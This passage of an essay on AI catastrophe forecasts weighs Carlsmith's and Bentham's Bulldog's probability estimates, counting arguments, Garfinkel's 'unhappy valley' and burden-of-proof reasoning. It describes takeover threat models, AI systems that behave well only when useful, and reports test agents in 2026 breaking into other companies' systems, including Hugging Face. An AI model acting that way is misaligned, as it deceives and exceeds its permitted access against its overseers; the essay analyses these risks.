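Carlsmith's total includes the chance that nobody can or wants to build such systems by 2070, whereas Yudkowsky's forecast is about what happens if somebody does. Dropping the first two claims makes the two estimates comparable, and Carlsmith's original figures for the remaining claims then give about 10%.

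The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar calculation in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to that review, lists his estimates. He gives humanity a 10% chance of never building AI systems that could seize power. If people do build them, he thinks there is a 70% chance that ordinary training is enough to align them. If it isn't, there is a 70% chance that better methods fix the problem. If those fail too, there is a 60% chance that people see a near miss and shut the systems down. Finally, there is a 20% chance that the systems could not defeat humanity anyway. On these estimates, the chance that all five ways of avoiding disaster fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

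The two estimates fit the four numbers only roughly, and neither counts failures that happen despite an adequate method.

| | Carlsmith, original figures | Bentham's Bulldog |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an adequate method (1 − *s*) | 40% | 9% |
| Without one, people go ahead and it ends in catastrophe (*b* × *f*) | 25% | 32% |
| Chance of catastrophe if such systems are feasible | 10% | 3% |

The two writers nearly agree about what happens without an adequate method, though Bentham's Bulldog is slightly more pessimistic. They disagree about whether people will have one. He gives a 70% chance that ordinary training will be enough, which amounts to rejecting the premise, since it means the solution probably exists already.

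His critic, an alignment researcher, accuses him of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an event into many stages tend to give each a middling probability, so the product is small however likely the event is. They also forget possible other routes to the same end, and they poorly imagine what the world would be like if the earlier stages had already gone badly. For example, if developers had tried every method and all had failed, people would probably be worse than usual at shutting things down.

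The critic shows that multiplying probabilities can also make survival look unlikely. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, which sounds modest, humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving a century. Bentham's Bulldog himself gives an 8% chance of disaster from people misusing AI, three times his figure for misalignment.

Carlsmith knew about these dangers. As a check, he recast his argument with three claims instead of six, then as a forecast that things will go well, and put the risk at about 5% each time. This is only mildly reassuring, and he admits he had become used to thinking in terms of the original six.

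Neither calculation is precise enough to settle anything, but both make it easier to see which number to argue about than a bare prediction of doom or safety does. In the reply to Bentham's Bulldog, for instance, the critic says his pessimism, like Yudkowsky and Soares's, comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. In the formula, that experience is evidence about *s*, but it cannot by itself justify a high *f*.

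### Whether safe outcomes are too rare to hit

The usual argument for a high *f* is that safe outcomes are a tiny share of all the possible ones. Gyges collects several versions. In one, Yudkowsky imagines the up to 2^1,000,000 minds that a million bits could describe. Any claim that no such mind has a certain property has that many chances to be false. In another, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

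Gyges's objection that training is not a random draw applies to all of them. The closest thing to a random draw is an untrained neural network, which produces noise.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the same objection in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), using airliner windows as an example. Most possible ways of building an airliner leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, only one of about 10^30 combinations of open and closed has them all closed, but nobody concludes from this that airliners will fly with open windows.

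The share of unsafe designs can be treated as the chance of failure only if the process is equally likely to produce each design. Suppose one design in a million is safe. If every design is equally likely, the chance of failure is 99.9999%. But if training is a million times as likely to produce each safe design as each unsafe one, the chance of failure is about 50%.

Image classifiers show how strong such a preference can be. There are 10^10,000 ways to give one of ten labels to each of 10,000 new pictures, and nearly all of these labellings are right for about 10% of the pictures. A network with enough weights to memorise random labels could have produced practically any of them, but ordinary training on correctly labelled pictures led to one that was right for 86%.

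Training on people's judgements can also provide a lot of information. The 900 choices that taught the simulated robot to do a backflip could in principle have picked out one possibility from 2^900, so the size of the space is not the real obstacle.

The pessimists have a better argument, which does not depend on the size of the space. As the CoinRun experiment showed, training cannot separate two goals that earn the same score. The reply to Bentham's Bulldog quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an AI trained to paint a barn red, which might instead care about bright colours or approving looks from its owner. The reply adds that people's judgements contain errors as well as gaps. An AI trained on slaveholders' approval would have learned to defend slavery.

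So the value of *f* depends on how many unintended goals would fit the training as well as the intended one does, and on which of them training tends to produce. Unintended goals evidently cause little trouble when language models handle everyday requests. But no one has measured either quantity for a superintelligence in situations that nobody could check, and counting possible minds can't replace those measurements.

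An AI with unintended goals would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. In *Defending Alignment*, a reply to the philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen and colleagues, Svarc points out that nation-states have long-term goals that conflict with many people's interests, and that this alone is not a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Similarly, he argues that a father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it does not follow that the father should always seek more. Most goals make some power useful, but the forecast of catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that taking power from everyone else would be the best plan for most goals an AI might plausibly have.

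Svarc also doubts that a list of alignment failures shows that alignment will fail. Cappelen and colleagues had cited cases in which a trained system pursued the wrong goal. In one, a language model given a sum to work out asked the user a needless question before answering. The researchers who published these cases had designed many of them to show the problem, and warned that they are a poor guide to how often it happens in practice. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are better evidence, because nobody designed them to misbehave. But the break-in is evidence that capable systems will break rules to get a good result, and a high *f* requires them to go much further.

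### Whether anyone would build it without a method

In the same interview, Garfinkel gives a reason to think that *b* is low. He considers training a robot to clean a house. If developers reward it only for removing dust, it will throw out dusty valuables and rip open sofa cushions to get at the dust inside. The developers will notice this long before the robot becomes superintelligent, and nobody will buy it. To make a robot that people want, they first need a better way of giving it goals, which is what alignment researchers are working on.

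On this view, goals and abilities develop together, and a developer who cannot give a system roughly the right goals does not have a capable system to release. Garfinkel concludes that alignment is less urgent than people had assumed, because there is no separate deadline for solving it. The argument also bears on *s*, since companies would have to improve alignment methods to have a product.

Carlsmith starts from a similar thought. If engineers could not build aeroplanes that stayed in the air, we would expect people not to fly rather than to keep dying in crashes. Product failures are also expensive for companies. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost it an estimated $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders.

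But a system can be useful and still unsafe. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees more intelligent than people and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees do not care about helping humans, but they will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. When the next pandemic came, someone would want a vaccine, and anyone who refused to use the chimpanzees would fall behind those who did, so people would gradually give them more influence. No one could sell a system that behaved badly all the time, so the dangerous system is one that behaves well whenever it is useful to do so.

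Garfinkel accepts part of this, saying there may be an "unhappy valley" in which methods are good enough to make a system seem to do what people want but not to make it really do so. His example is an AI that plans cities, because the harm from a bad plan can take years to appear. When Lempel asked whether a more general system would be different, Garfinkel doubted it, because making a system more flexible does not separate its goals from its abilities. He also expected people to see small failures well before large ones.

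Events since then support both sides. Companies needed a method for getting language models to follow instructions before they had a popular product, as Garfinkel's argument implies. By 2026, however, they were selling agents that did hours of useful work, and agents under test broke into other companies' systems. His "unhappy valley" seems a fair description of that year. The failures came early and were small enough to survive, as he had hoped. They slowed developers for a few weeks, and newer models followed.

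The number of developers also affects *b*. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 90% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is about 35%, so *b* is about 65% even though each developer is fairly careful. In practice the decisions are not independent, because a competitor's launch makes it harder to wait and a shared law makes it easier. Carlsmith expects the less cautious developers to go first and put pressure on the rest. He also lists technologies that people could have pursued but held back from, including human cloning, and thinks a frightening accident could produce a similar response to AI.

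### A burden of proof is different from a probability

Regulators routinely apply the rule of action, that nobody should build something until it has been shown to be safe. In the United States, the manufacturer of a new airliner must show the Federal Aviation Administration that the design meets its safety rules. Officials usually require that any failure that would destroy the aircraft have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission will not license a reactor without reasonable assurance from the applicant that the public will be safe. When officials refuse a design, they are not claiming that it would crash or melt down, and many uncertified designs would probably run for years without an accident.

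A burden of proof determines who has to produce evidence, and how much, before something may go ahead, while a probability estimates how likely an outcome is. Even if failure is unlikely, it can be right to wait for more evidence of safety when the possible harm is much larger than the harm of waiting. Suppose a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a delay, and waiting would remove the danger. Waiting is then the better choice if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. The optimist is right to call a 9% chance of failure unlikely, but it is ninety times that threshold.

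The standard of proof should therefore rise with the potential harm. Carlsmith compares a bridge with a laboratory storing an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody expects a bridge to withstand a nuclear attack, but he thinks the laboratory should, because even a small chance of releasing the virus is too high.

The rule also has drawbacks. If Congress had demanded a demonstration of safety in 1824 before allowing high-pressure boilers on steamboats, engineers could not have supplied one for decades, and passengers had reasons to want the boats. Carlsmith thinks the retreat from nuclear power after its accidents plausibly did more harm than good. And waiting helps only if somebody works on alignment in the meantime, because otherwise *s* stays the same.

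"It isn't safe" can mean either that something will do harm or that nobody has shown it won't, so people can confuse the two without being dishonest. Pessimists do this when they treat the case for waiting as a forecast, and optimists do it when they think a low chance of disaster answers that case.

### Treating ignorance as safety

The opposite mistake is to take ignorance as a reason for confidence. Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, the argument that we have no idea what will happen and "Therefore, it'll be fine." He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels. Cowen argued that catastrophe from AI is a distant possibility, like every other future, and that people should go ahead.

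Astral Codex Ten considers three ways to repair the argument. The first is that inventions almost never destroy humanity, which raises the problem of choosing what to compare AI with. The second is that there are many possible futures and only one of them is extinction, but nothing guarantees that those futures are equally likely. Alexander imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be traders, missionaries, scientists or long dead, and someone who listed a hundred such possibilities could put the chance that they kill everyone at 1%, or lower still with a longer list.

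This is the pessimists' counting error in reverse. Pessimists count possible minds and conclude that disaster is nearly certain, while others make the same mistake with possible futures and conclude that it is nearly impossible. Both assume that every item on their list is equally likely, so their conclusions depend on how many items they list.

The third repair treats anything unproven as having no chance of being true, which puts the whole burden of proof on the people who are worried. Alexander's example is from the start of the Covid pandemic, before anyone had studied whether the virus spread between people. By his account, doctors took the lack of studies as reassuring and told the public there was no evidence that it spread this way.

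Cowen makes a fair point that Alexander's repairs leave out. Destruction is easier to describe than a future in which many things slowly adjust to one another, so people who spend a long time imagining what AI might do may drift towards pessimism for that reason alone. This is a reason to distrust vivid stories of disaster, but it doesn't show that disaster is unlikely.

Alexander's rule is that a person with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but he reached his 33% estimate for human extinction from AI by thinking about the particulars. The rule is less reliable than it sounds, because the result depends on how someone divides the question. A person who knows nothing and asks only whether AI will cause a catastrophe gets 50%. Giving 50% to each of *s*, *b*, *f* and *g* in the formula produces 38%, and giving 50% to each of Carlsmith's six claims produces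 less than 2%. Karnofsky refuses to trust odds below 10% or above 90%, which is a more modest response to the same ignorance, but he reached that position by weighing particular hopes against particular dangers. Complete ignorance is compatible with all of these numbers, so it cannot justify choosing one over the others.
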